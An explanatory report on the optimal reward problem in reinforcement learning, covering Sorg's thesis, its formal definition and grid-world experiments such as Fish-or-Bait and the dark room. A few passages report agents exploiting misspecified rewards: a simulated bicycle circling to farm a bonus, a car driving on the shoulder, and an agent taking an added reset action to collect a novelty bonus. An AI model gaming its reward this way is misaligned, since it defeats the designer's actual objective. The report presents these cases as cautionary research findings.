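# The Optimal Reward Problem and Agent Rewards That Differ from the Designer's Objective

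## Rewards, returns and the two jobs a reward function does

The optimal reward problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers usually reward the program for achieving their own objective. But a program with little time, memory or foresight may do better on that objective when it learns from a different reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with evolution as the designer. Sorg's doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), applied it to an engineer designing a single artificial agent.

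### The vocabulary

A robot vacuum cleaner starts each day in a bedroom, which opens onto a hall, which leads to a kitchen with crumbs on the floor. The robot's control program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step the agent is in some *state* (here, which room it is in and whether the crumbs are still there) and picks an *action*: stay put, move to a neighbouring room, or vacuum. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Picking up the crumbs gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the day ends once the crumbs are gone. The rule that assigns these numbers is the *reward function*. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its *policy*. If the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, the whole arrangement is a *Markov decision process*,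 the standard mathematical model in the field.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward from now on. Most methods *discount* later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the kitchen and vacuums collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the bedroom is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Discounting gives the short route a higher return than the long one and keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

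The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. On the direct route the bedroom has a value of 0.81, the hall 0.9 and the kitchen 1. The hall gives no reward itself, so its value comes entirely from rewards the agent receives later.

### Two kinds of agent

Most of the experiments on optimal rewards use one of two simple agents. The first is the Q-learner, which keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action: its current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the action leads to reward r and a new state s′, the agent corrects the entry:

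$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it takes a random one, since it might otherwise never discover that a neglected action was good. (Sorg typically sets α and ε to 0.1 and γ to 0.99.) In the flat, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a table full of zeros, the first day changes a single entry: vacuuming in the kitchen rises from 0 to 0.1. If the robot goes straight to the kitchen on the second day, the move from hall to kitchen rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. On the third day the move from bedroom to hall reaches 0.00081. The reward's influence moves back one room a day. Q-learning converges on the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but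 only in the limit, and an agent with a fixed lifetime may stop while its estimates are still far from those values.

The second agent is a planner. It has a model of the environment, which it can build by counting: the estimated probability T(s′ | s, a) is the share of past occasions on which action a in state s led to s′. Before each move it looks d steps ahead and computes

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\,\big], \qquad Q_0(s,a) = 0$$

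It then takes the action with the highest result, breaking ties at random. The number d is the planning depth. At depth 0, every action scores zero and the agent moves at random. At depth 1, it takes the action with the best immediate reward, and with unlimited depth it finds the best policy according to its model. From the bedroom, a planner of depth 3 finds the crumbs, but one of depth 2 finds only zeros and wanders, even if its model of the flat is perfect. Planning deeper takes more computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. With four actions and no chance events, looking eight steps ahead means considering 65,536 sequences of actions.

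### Judging and guiding

In the vacuum cleaner example, one reward function does two jobs. The owner can add up the rewards to measure how well the robot has done, and the robot learns from the same rewards. Sorg notes that standard practice combines these jobs, and proposes using a separate function for each. The designer's objective, called the *objective reward* when it is given step by step, expresses the designer's preferences and is used to judge the agent. The *agent reward* guides the agent. It is part of the agent's design, like the learning rate, and the best choice is whichever one leads to the highest score on the designer's objective.

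Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants only for it to win as many games as possible. The obvious reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss, but then the program gets feedback only once, at the end of a long game. A planner would have to search to the end of the game to find that reward, and a learner would have to work out which of its many moves led to it. So the designer might also reward capturing the opponent's queen. The designer doesn't value the capture for its own sake, but the reward for it arrives early enough for the program to use.

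The usual advice to students of reinforcement learning is to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Sorg reports a similar failure from earlier work, in which a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for riding towards its goal, with no penalty for riding away, and went round in circles. But this advice assumes that the reward function has to define the goal. If a separate objective defines it, the designer can test whether a bonus for capturing the queen helps by training one program with the bonus and one without, then keeping the one that wins more games.

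The agent's objective can also differ from the designer's in less deliberate ways. Sorg points out that designers often run Q-learners that discount future reward but judge them by undiscounted totals, which is a slightly different objective. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express goals, separately treats the case where the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does. For example, the owner of the vacuum cleaner can look under the fridge, but if the robot has no sensor there, no reward it computes from its own observations can match the owner's judgement exactly.

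A designer who wants to give the agent the objective unaltered must still choose among many reward functions that express the same preferences. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.05 from the reward at each step lowers every return by 5. The new function evaluates policies as the old one did, but it guides learning differently. If most steps previously gave zero reward and a Q-learner's table starts at zero, the values of actions it has tried now fall below those of untried actions, so it explores far more at the start. In his first experiment, Sorg compares the optimal reward with the best shifted version of the objective reward, so that an improvement can't come merely from the choice of constant.

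### The critic inside the organism

Textbook diagrams show reward coming to the agent from the environment, where a "critic" scores the agent's behaviour. This suggests that reward is a fact about the outside world that the designer has to accept. Singh and colleagues call this picture seriously misleading for anyone comparing reinforcement learning with animals, and they divide the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the animal's skin or the robot's casing. The internal environment is everything inside the body except the component that learns from reward, and it contains the critic. In an animal, the critic corresponds to something like the dopamine system.

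Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the "agent" in reinforcement learning theory is one component of an animal or robot. Its "actions" can include releasing a hormone or changing an internal setting, as well as movements. The theory's "reward" is a reward *signal*. Food is a reward in the everyday sense, and the signal is what the nervous system produces in response to it. The same food can produce a strong signal in a hungry animal and a weak one in an animal that has just eaten.

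Sorg observes that few environments contain a critic that produces suitable numbers. In practice, therefore, the designer builds one. Even if the vacuum cleaner's owner gives feedback by pressing a "good job" button, code has to turn the press into a number, and the designer decides which number. The critic is inside the robot but outside the learner, so the designer can rewrite it at will but the learner can't.

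### Reward, value and curiosity

Psychologists distinguish primary reward, which works on an animal without any learning, from secondary reward, which gets its force from having predicted primary reward in the past. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the difference between the critic's output and learned value. Barto gives the example of a backgammon program that makes an early move which sets up a much later advance and finally a win. The move itself earns nothing from the critic. A program with a good value function nevertheless treats it as an immediate gain, because the predicted return goes up. (The literature sometimes calls the component that learns these predictions an "adaptive critic", which invites confusion with the critic that issues the primary reward.)

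Everything in this report about choosing a reward concerns primary rewards. The distinction also matters for the chess program. Given enough games, a program rewarded only for winning could learn that taking the queen usually raises its expected return. By adding a reward for queen captures, the designer builds in from the start what the program would otherwise have to discover. How much that helps depends on how much the program would have learned without it.

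A second distinction, between extrinsic and intrinsic reward, is independent of the first. Extrinsic motivation means doing something for a specific outcome, such as food or a prize, while intrinsic motivation means doing it for its own sake. There is old evidence that animals have intrinsic motivation. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no external reward, and rats crossed electrified grids to explore unfamiliar places. In artificial agents, an intrinsic reward is one that the critic gives for something other than the task, such as novelty or progress in learning.

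If all reward signals arise inside the organism, calling a reward "internal" doesn't distinguish intrinsic rewards from others. The monkeys' pleasure in a puzzle depended on an object outside them, and the appeal of food depends on the state of the body. According to a longer-lived theory, intrinsic reward is secondary reward, and animals explore because exploring has led to food before. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues that followed the 2009 one, explains why most psychologists abandoned this theory. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn any such connection. A secondary reward also loses its effect unless it continues to be paired with the primary reward, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without that pairing.

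They therefore count intrinsic rewards as primary, meaning built in from the start of the agent's life, but doubt that a sharp line separates them from extrinsic ones. They place eating and play at different points on a single scale, because both contribute to reproductive success but eating does so more directly and reliably. This simplifies things for the designer of a machine. A bonus for novelty and a bonus for capturing a queen are both candidate parts of the agent reward, and the designer can test either one by checking whether the agent does better on the objective with it or without it.

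### A designer who knows the objective

That test assumes the designer can say what "better" means. Sorg states this assumption explicitly, and most work on the optimal reward problem shares it. He illustrates how it can fail with a self-driving car whose designer punishes crashes and rewards arrival, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because the designer did not think to forbid it. Finding out what a designer really prefers is a separate task, called *preference elicitation*, which Sorg sets aside.

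Much of the literature on AI safety is about that other task. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) contrasts inverse reward design with the optimal reward problem, in which a designer may do well to give a limited agent a reward that differs from the true objective. In inverse reward design, the reward differs because the designer is limited and made a mistake, and the agent should treat it as evidence of what the designer meant. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise begins with a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly and an agent that optimises an approximation to them.

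Both lines of work describe an agent whose reward is not its designer's objective, but solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A search for the optimal reward scores every candidate against the designer's stated objective. If the car's designer forgot to mention the shoulder in that objective, the search will favour whichever reward produces the quickest crash-free trip, which may well be along the shoulder.

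## The formal statement of the optimal reward problem

Sorg writes the search for the optimal reward as a single equation:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. M is the environment, and G(R) is an agent G that learns from or plans with the reward function R. Everything else about the agent, such as its algorithm, learning rate and planning depth, belongs to G and stays fixed. The agent's interaction with the environment produces a history h, the complete sequence of observations and actions. Both the agent and the environment can behave randomly, so M⟨G(R)⟩ is a probability distribution over histories, and the symbol ∼ means that h is drawn from it. U(h) is the designer's score for the history, and 𝔼 is the average of that score over all possible histories, weighted by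 their probability. The search set ℛ contains the reward functions the designer is willing to consider. The operator arg max returns the member of ℛ with the highest average score, which is the optimal reward R*.

The score U combines the objective reward function, R_O, with a rule for accumulating its outputs over time, such as summing or averaging them. The agent has its own accumulation rule. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the designer choose this rule along with the agent's reward. In his thesis, Sorg varies only the reward, partly because the algorithm often determines the rule. Q-learning, for instance, needs discounting to converge in many environments.

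The equation does not include the agent's own total reward, so R matters only through the behaviour it produces. A reward function that gives the agent a thousand points an hour is no better than one that gives it two, if the agent behaves the same way under both.

### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, S and M (here M is a state, not the whole environment). The agent starts at S, where "take" adds 1 to the designer's score and ends the episode, while "go" leads to M. At M, "finish" adds 3 to the score and ends the episode, while "back" returns to S. Every action also subtracts 0.5, and an episode lasts at most 10 steps. The best behaviour is to go and then finish, which scores −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0.

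The agent is a planner with a perfect model and no discounting. At depth 1, it compares only immediate rewards. If the designer gives it the objective as its reward, taking is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and going is worth −0.5, so the agent takes, and the designer gets 0.5. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for entering M, going is worth 1.5, so the agent goes. At M, it compares 2.5 for finishing with −0.5 for going back, and finishes. The agent's rewards add up to 4.0, but the designer doesn't count the bonus and gets 2.0.

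At depth 2, the planner's search from S reaches the 3. With the objective as its reward, going is worth −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0, so the planner finds the better route without the bonus. It takes the same route with the bonus, so the designer gets 2.0 in both cases. Going back from M to collect a second bonus would be worth −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0, less than the 2.5 for finishing.

If the search set contains only these two reward functions, the one with the bonus is R* for the depth-1 planner, and both are optimal for the depth-2 planner. The optimum often isn't unique. Any bonus above 1 would work equally well for the depth-1 planner, because the bonus only has to make going look better than taking. A reward that suits one planner may not suit a deeper one. At depth 3, the bonus of 2 would make the planner move back and forth between the two states to collect it again.

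### The evolutionary version

The 2009 definition by Singh and colleagues has a fitness function F in place of U. F gives each history a number, such as the amount of food the animal ate in its life. It also has a whole distribution of environments in place of one. In their longer paper, Singh and colleagues write it with two averages:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

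Here A is the agent, r_A its reward function and 𝓡_A the search set. The outer average is over environments E, which occur with probabilities P, and the inner average is over the histories the agent might live through in each. Averaging over environments matches evolution, because an animal's descendants don't all live in the same place. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, for example, the locations of food and water differ from one lifetime to the next. The reward can therefore capture only what the environments have in common, and each agent has to learn the rest.

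Sorg points out that the two versions are equivalent. If food lies to the north in half of the environments and to the south in the other half, we can describe them as a single environment that begins with a coin toss to decide where the food is. The average score in this combined environment is half the average for north plus half the average for south, which equals the double average. Every reward function therefore has the same score in both versions, so the same one is optimal. Conversely, a single environment is just a distribution with all its probability on one member.

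Even if each of the two environments is a Markov decision process, the combined one usually isn't from the agent's point of view, because what happens next depends on a coin toss the agent can't observe. The 2009 paper's definition covered only Markov decision processes, though the paper suggested that this restriction would be easy to relax, and the longer paper that followed dropped it. Sorg's version avoids the difficulty by treating the entire history so far as the state.

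Researchers still use the same formula. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on methods that adjust rewards during training, credits Sorg and his co-authors with the general template. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) write nearly the same arg max over a set of programs written by language models. *R^2E* (2026), another system in which a language model writes the rewards, uses the task score only to select among them, and the agent never observes that score during training.

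### The guarantee

The definition comes with one general result. Write V(R) for the designer's expected score when the agent uses R, that is, for the whole expression after the arg max. By definition, V(R*) ≥ V(R) for every R in the search set. If the objective reward R_O is in the search set, it is one of those R, and therefore

$$V(R^*) \ge V(R_O).$$

The proof requires that a best member exists, which is always true of a finite search set. It does not depend on how the agent learns, what the environment is like or whether the agent and the designer accumulate rewards in the same way. Singh and colleagues make the condition part of their definition by requiring every search set to contain the reward that translates fitness directly. Sorg leaves the choice to the designer, but all his experiments satisfy the condition. By the same reasoning, adding candidates to the search set can never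 lower the best available score.

The result is easy to prove because it is fairly weak. The gain may be zero, as it is for the planner of depth 2, and the guarantee covers only the stated score. In the system by Cardenoso and Caarls, a language model generates that score from a written description of the task, and the score may not match what the user had in mind.

### Fish-or-Bait

Experiments are needed to determine how large the gain is and what the optimal reward looks like. Sorg begins with a 6×6 grid, divided by barriers, that has an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and of fish in the bottom right. The agent can move in four directions, pick up one worm at a time, and eat. It can eat worms on the spot at the worm corner. To eat a fish, it has to carry a worm to the fish corner, and if it executes "eat" on the way, it eats the worm.

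The objective reward is 0.04 for eating a worm, 1.0 for eating a fish and 0 for any other step. The designer's score is the sum of this reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. One fish is worth 25 worms, and an agent that stands in the worm corner can eat a worm at every step, so fishing earns more reward only if the round trip takes fewer than 25 steps. It does in this grid, but fishing is much harder to learn.

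The agent is a Q-learner with Sorg's usual settings and a table that starts at zero. It observes its position, whether it is carrying a worm, and its hunger level. It is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished otherwise. Each reward function in the search set assigns one number to each hunger level. Sorg tried 39 numbers for each level, ranging from −1 to 1 and packed more closely near zero, which makes 59,319 combinations, including the objective. He used brute force to find the best combination for every horizon from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

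The comparison is with the best constant shift of the objective, which Sorg picked separately for each horizon from constants between −1 and 1.

Averaged over 200 runs, the agent with the optimal reward did better than the agent with the shifted objective at every horizon. The lead was small at horizons up to 25,000 steps, since both agents mostly ate worms. At horizons of 26,000 steps or more, the agent with the optimal reward fished. The agent with the shifted objective didn't switch to fishing until the horizon reached 40,000 steps, and beyond that point it stayed roughly 450 points behind, the equivalent of 450 fish.

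The rewards themselves changed with the horizon as follows:

| Horizon (steps) | Optimal reward for eating a worm | Optimal reward for eating a fish | What the agent mostly eats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

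The middle row is surprising because the best reward for the agent makes fish something to avoid, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm. An agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If its life is shorter than that, it will hardly ever catch a fish, so there is no need to reward or punish fishing. With a life of, say, 20,000 steps, it could learn, but it wouldn't have enough time left to make up for the worms it missed while learning, so a large negative reward for fish keeps it from starting.

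Above 26,000 steps, learning to fish is worthwhile, but the agent can eat its worm at any point on the way to the fish corner. Penalizing it for eating worms teaches it to keep them as bait. The best shifted objective also comes to penalize eating worms, but only weakly, as its reward for worms changes from slightly positive to slightly negative at about 40,000 steps. It can't penalize worms heavily without also lowering the reward for fish, because the gap between the two rewards is fixed at 0.96.

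Sorg concludes that the optimal reward need not rank outcomes as the designer does, which is a stronger claim than that it contains some extra bonuses. Someone who saw only the agent reward for a horizon of 20,000 steps would infer that the designer disliked fish.

### What the optimal reward depends on

Sorg also varied the agent's exploration rate ε. An agent with a higher ε is more likely to eat the bait before it reaches the fish. He found that the horizon at which the optimal reward switches from worms to fish rises with ε. Two designers with the same grid and objective should therefore choose different rewards if their agents explore at different rates. The choice also depends on planning depth, since of the planners of depth 1 and 2, only the depth-1 planner needs the bonus.

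The horizon can count as part of the objective, if the designer stops scoring the agent after a certain number of steps, or as part of the environment, if the food disappears at that time, and the mathematics is the same either way. Sorg takes the experiment as evidence that the optimal reward depends on both the objective and the environment. That seems right, though both conclusions then rest on a single manipulation.

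The two-state example shows the difference between them. If the designer valued finishing at 1 instead of 3, the bonus would lower the depth-1 planner's score from 0.5 to 0, because the planner would still go to M but get less there. If the objective stayed the same but the "finish" action stopped working, the planner with the bonus would spend all ten steps in and around M and score −5, while the planner with the plain objective would still score 0.5.

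In *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, Guo, Singh and Lewis varied only the objective in a 3×3 maze with food on one side and a shelter that kept breaking down. Some tasks gave more weight to eating, others to repairing the shelter. The agent planned too shallowly to act well on the objective. Its extra reward depended on how long ago it had last visited a location, multiplied by a coefficient that could be positive or negative. The best coefficient was positive when food mattered most, which made the agent explore, and negative when the shelter mattered most, which kept it close to places it had just been.

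### Reuse, estimation error and cost

Because the optimal reward is specific to an agent, environment and objective, the guarantee no longer holds if any of them changes. In the maze experiment, Guo and colleagues let agents improve their rewards over long sequences of tasks. Starting each task with the previous task's reward helped when tasks lasted 50 steps on average, but it was worse than starting from the new objective when they lasted 500. Learning a rule that maps objectives to agent rewards, and using it to choose the starting reward for each new task, worked at every duration.

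In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) changed the environment instead. The experiment searched for rewards that help agents solve small grid puzzles with keys and doors. Each candidate reward added a bonus to the task reward based on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Twelve numbers specified the bonus. Setting its weights to zero leaves only the task reward, so the search set included the designer's objective.

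The reward that Metoyer selected on two puzzles also did better on a third than the task reward alone or a standard novelty bonus. However, agents trained on it solved the third puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents trained on a reward with hand-written events for keys and locked doors solved it in all 20. Metoyer then changed one of the original puzzles by adding an action that reset the internal counters behind the bonus, so the bonus rewarded the agent for taking that action. The average success rate over the course of training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Before the change, the selected reward had done better than the task reward alone, but now it did worse.

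Even in the original environment, a designer doesn't know V(R) and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Singh and colleagues say that finding the true optimum is usually intractable, so they settle for a good reward. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, the search may overrate the chosen reward by δ and underrate the objective by δ, so the chosen reward may be worse than the objective by as much as 2δ. The search can therefore leave the designer worse off than using the objective itself when the best candidate's true gain over the objective is less than 2δ.

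Large searches make this worse because some of the hundreds of candidates will have scored well by luck. Metoyer gave each candidate three training runs per puzzle and then retested the leaders with ten new runs. The scores of the top three from CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates its sampling around earlier successes, fell from 0.707 to 0.587, 0.692 to 0.596 and 0.676 to 0.497, so the original leader was no longer the best of the three. Metoyer attributes the drops to a winner's curse, the tendency of a selected maximum to be an overestimate. A winner's curse should also have lowered the scores of the top three from a plain random search, but they rose slightly, so six finalists are probably too few to measure the effect.

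The equation also omits the computation needed to search for a reward function. Metoyer's two searches took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, or some 3.1 billion steps, to choose two sets of twelve numbers. Cardenoso and Caarls report that the average reward function their language models produce fails, so a designer has to run the whole search several times to find a good one. An agent trained directly on the objective could have used the same computation for more practice or deeper planning.

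*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) makes this comparison explicit. Weak mitigation means that some reward in the search set outperforms the objective, regardless of how much effort it took to find. Strong mitigation requires the designer to do better even when the search draws on the same budget. Weak mitigation, which is all that most earlier results had shown, may still be worthwhile if the designer uses the reward long enough to make up for the search.

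To test for the strong kind, they built agents that adjust their own reward while they act, and gave them the same computing time per decision as ordinary planners. In a small foraging grid, the reward-adjusting agents did better than the ordinary planners when the limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. At those limits, it was better to plan less deeply and use the time saved to improve the reward.

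The result also held in the board game Othello, a much larger problem. Adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per move with the deepest and most thorough planning tested. But when given equal time per move, agents that adjusted their reward still played better than agents that spent all their time planning.

In the foraging grid, the advantage disappeared once the time limit rose above 0.22 milliseconds. An ordinary planner then had time to look far enough ahead to do well on the objective itself. At depth 11 it acted optimally, so changing the reward could not improve its performance.

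## How a different reward makes up for an agent's limits

The foraging result fits a general claim that Sorg and colleagues made in 2010. They argued that a well-chosen reward helps because it makes up for the agent's limits, and that the right reward depends on those limits. They tested this claim in five experiments, each pairing a limited agent with a reward meant to offset its limit.

### Four agents and a puzzle

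In his thesis, Sorg makes the claim precise by comparing four agents. Here the designer chooses the whole agent, including its reward. A real designer can choose only agents that the available computer can run, while an imaginary one could choose any possible agent. Each letter in the table stands for the agent of its kind that does best on the designer's objective.

| | Agents the designer can run | All possible agents |
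| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective reward | A | B |
| Best reward in the search set | C | D |

Moving right or down in the table adds options without removing any, so the score can't fall. B and D score the same, because the set of all possible agents already includes one that does as well on the objective as anything can. If V is the designer's expected score, then

$$V(A) \le V(C) \le V(B) = V(D).$$

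The gap between A and B is how much the designer loses because of the agent's limits. The definitions guarantee only that C scores at least as high as A and no higher than B. Sorg claims that in many environments C scores strictly higher than A, so a different reward recovers part of the loss.

The experiments test a simpler version of this. They fix the planning depth and other settings, then compare using the objective as the reward with using the best reward found for that agent, instead of searching for the best agent the designer could run. The results can show that a reward helps a given agent, but they can't rule out that changing something else would have helped as much.

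It isn't obvious why a different reward should help. As Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising the objective will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too.

But some rewards leave the agent much less to work out than others. Suppose the designer knows the best policy π and uses this reward:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

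A planner of depth 1 will follow π, because every other action carries a penalty of 1. A deeper planner will do the same, even if its model of the environment is completely wrong, because following π carries no penalty in whatever state it expects to reach. At the other extreme, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else makes reaching the goal depend entirely on the agent's planning and model.

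The useful rewards lie between the designer's objective and a reward that spells out the best policy, since a designer who knew that policy could simply program it in. They demand less foresight or knowledge from the agent than the objective does, but still leave it to work out how to act. The agent needs a reward that it can pursue with the abilities it has and whose pursuit also serves the objective, so it doesn't have to become better at maximising rewards in general.

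### Planning too few steps ahead

The first experiment uses a 3×3 grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and the agent can change rows only in the left column. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm from anywhere, and the designer wants it to eat as many worms per step as possible in the long run.

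The agent is a planner that learns its model by counting. The longest trip to a new worm takes six moves, then one step to eat and one more before the reward registers, so a planner of depth 8 can always find a route to the worm. At lower depths, every plan scores zero from some places, and the agent wanders at random until it comes within range of the worm.

Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently:

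$$R = \beta_O\,\phi_O + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here φ_O is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The recency feature, 1 − 1/c, is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two, and 0.99 if it was a hundred. The weights β_O and β_c define the search set, and setting β_O = 1 and β_c = 0 gives the objective.

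With a positive β_c, an agent too far from the worm to plan a route to it still has a reason to go somewhere it hasn't been lately. It explores the corridors systematically, which brings it within planning range of the worm sooner than wandering does. The bonus for an action grows back after the agent takes it, so the agent never stops exploring, which suits a world where the food keeps moving.

The researchers searched for the best weights at each depth from 0 to 9, then tested them in 200 runs of 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the bonus made no difference, because an agent that doesn't look ahead ignores its reward. At depths 8 and 9, the objective alone already produced the best behaviour. The bonus helped a great deal at the depths in between, especially the middling ones. In some cases an agent with the bonus did at least as well as an agent that used the objective alone but looked two steps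 further ahead, which meant considering 25 times as many sequences of actions.

They expect other limits to show the same pattern, with little gain for agents that are too weak to use any reward or strong enough not to need a different one. Most earlier work on modified rewards tried to make agents learn faster. Here the designer cares only about the long-run rate of eating, so faster learning can't explain the gain.

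### A worm the agent can't see

The second experiment uses the same grid and the same two features, but now the agent can see the worm only when they are on the same square. Its planning depth is effectively unlimited, but it treats its current observation as the complete state of the world. The worm can't be at the end of any corridor the agent has visited since its last meal, but the agent has no way to represent this.

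The agent ate 0.0000086 worms per step when its reward was the objective, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step, about 700 times as many. With the best reward, the first agent ate 0.0745 per step. An agent that kept track of where the worm could still be, and planned accordingly, ate 0.1153.

Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment with lifetimes of 10,000 steps and found the same order: about 1 worm with the objective as the reward, 61 with random behaviour and 409 with the best reward. They attribute the objective's poor result to the agent's model, which "hallucinates" food where the agent has found it before. Suppose the agent has just eaten at the end of the top corridor. The next worm is in another corridor and will stay there until the agent eats it. But the agent's counts include finding a worm at the end of the top corridor, so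 the model predicts some chance of finding another there. Each failure lowers the estimate without bringing it to zero. The model also assumes that any action the agent has never tried will change nothing, so the agent sees no value in exploring and keeps going back to the same place.

The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and recency a weight of 0.989. Sorg explains that the recency bonus must be large to outweigh the agent's false predictions of food nearby. The agent still makes those predictions, but the more it revisits one place, the more attractive the bonus elsewhere becomes by comparison. The agent's behaviour resembles a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next.

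This gain may be inflated, because the agent rewarded with the objective never explored on purpose. A designer who saw it do so much worse than chance would surely have made it take some random actions. Bratman and colleagues later ran a fairer comparison in a larger foraging grid, where planners that learned their own models took a random action 10% of the time. Agents that adjusted their own rewards still did better at every time limit tested, partly because the exploration bonuses helped them learn the model faster.

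The other reason is that the recency feature contains information about the past, which the agent otherwise lacks. The experiment therefore compares an agent without this memory to one whose reward supplies it. Sorg acknowledges that he ignored the computation needed to calculate the reward, and that in principle a designer could move all of an agent's computation into its reward function. In this case the extra memory is small, consisting of the time the agent last took each action for each observation. Using it also takes much less computation than planning with every possible belief about the worm's location, as the agent that reached 0.1153 did.

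### Places the agent models badly

In the next two experiments, the agent's model is wrong in one part of the world. In the dark room, another 3×3 grid, the worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners. The shortest way between them leads through two dark squares that the agent can't tell apart. The agent plans to unlimited depth, but its model assumes that its next observed location depends only on its action and its current observed location. That assumption fails in the dark, because the same move has different results from the two squares. With the objective as its reward, the agent repeatedly enters the dark squares and leaves on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other.

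Sorg and colleagues penalized the agent in situations where its model was making errors. If the model assigns an outcome probability p, the error is 1 − p when that outcome occurs and −p when it doesn't. For each outcome, the agent keeps a running average of the error, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new error. The feature used for the penalty is the square of this average, averaged over the model's predictions of the agent's location, the worm's location and hunger.

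This measure is meant to distinguish a bad model from chance. In this world, each move has a 10% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. If the model correctly predicts that a move will succeed with probability 0.9, then in ten typical attempts its error is 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once. These add up to zero, so the running average fluctuates near zero. In the dark room, the errors can keep the same sign, because a move that keeps failing from one square would have worked from the other.

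At the start, the agent's model is bad everywhere, so a penalty for model error discourages the agent from going anywhere. The reward therefore also includes a small bonus for unfamiliar actions, which shrinks each time the agent tries them. The best weights for the dark room were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for unfamiliarity. With these weights, the agent took the longer route.

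In the windy world, the obstacle is a fan in the bottom middle square that always blows away from the worm. In that square, the agent's intended move fails 95% of the time, and the agent moves away from the worm instead. The agent's model assumes that its movement doesn't depend on where the worm is, so it can't represent wind that changes direction with the worm's position. An agent whose reward is the designer's objective keeps trying to push past the fan, although walking around it would be quicker.

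The researchers searched for the best reward in each world and then tried it in the other. They also tried a version with rounded weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05. The scores are in worms per step:

| Agent reward | Dark room | Windy world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero everywhere (random behaviour) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found in the windy world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
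| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Benchmark: best behaviour that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

All three designed rewards came close to the benchmark in both worlds. In the dark room, however, the benchmark is not the best possible score. Sorg notes that an agent that could keep track of its position would probably walk straight through the dark, but he didn't build one. So the reward steers the agent towards the best behaviour its faulty model can support, rather than towards what an unlimited agent would do.

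Sorg argues that rewards should transfer well between environments because they affect behaviour through the agent's model. The penalty depends only on the agent's own errors, not on dark rooms or fans, and the agent uses its model of each world to work out how to avoid those errors. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary, which seems right because the two worlds are the same size, have the same kind of food, and both call for a detour.

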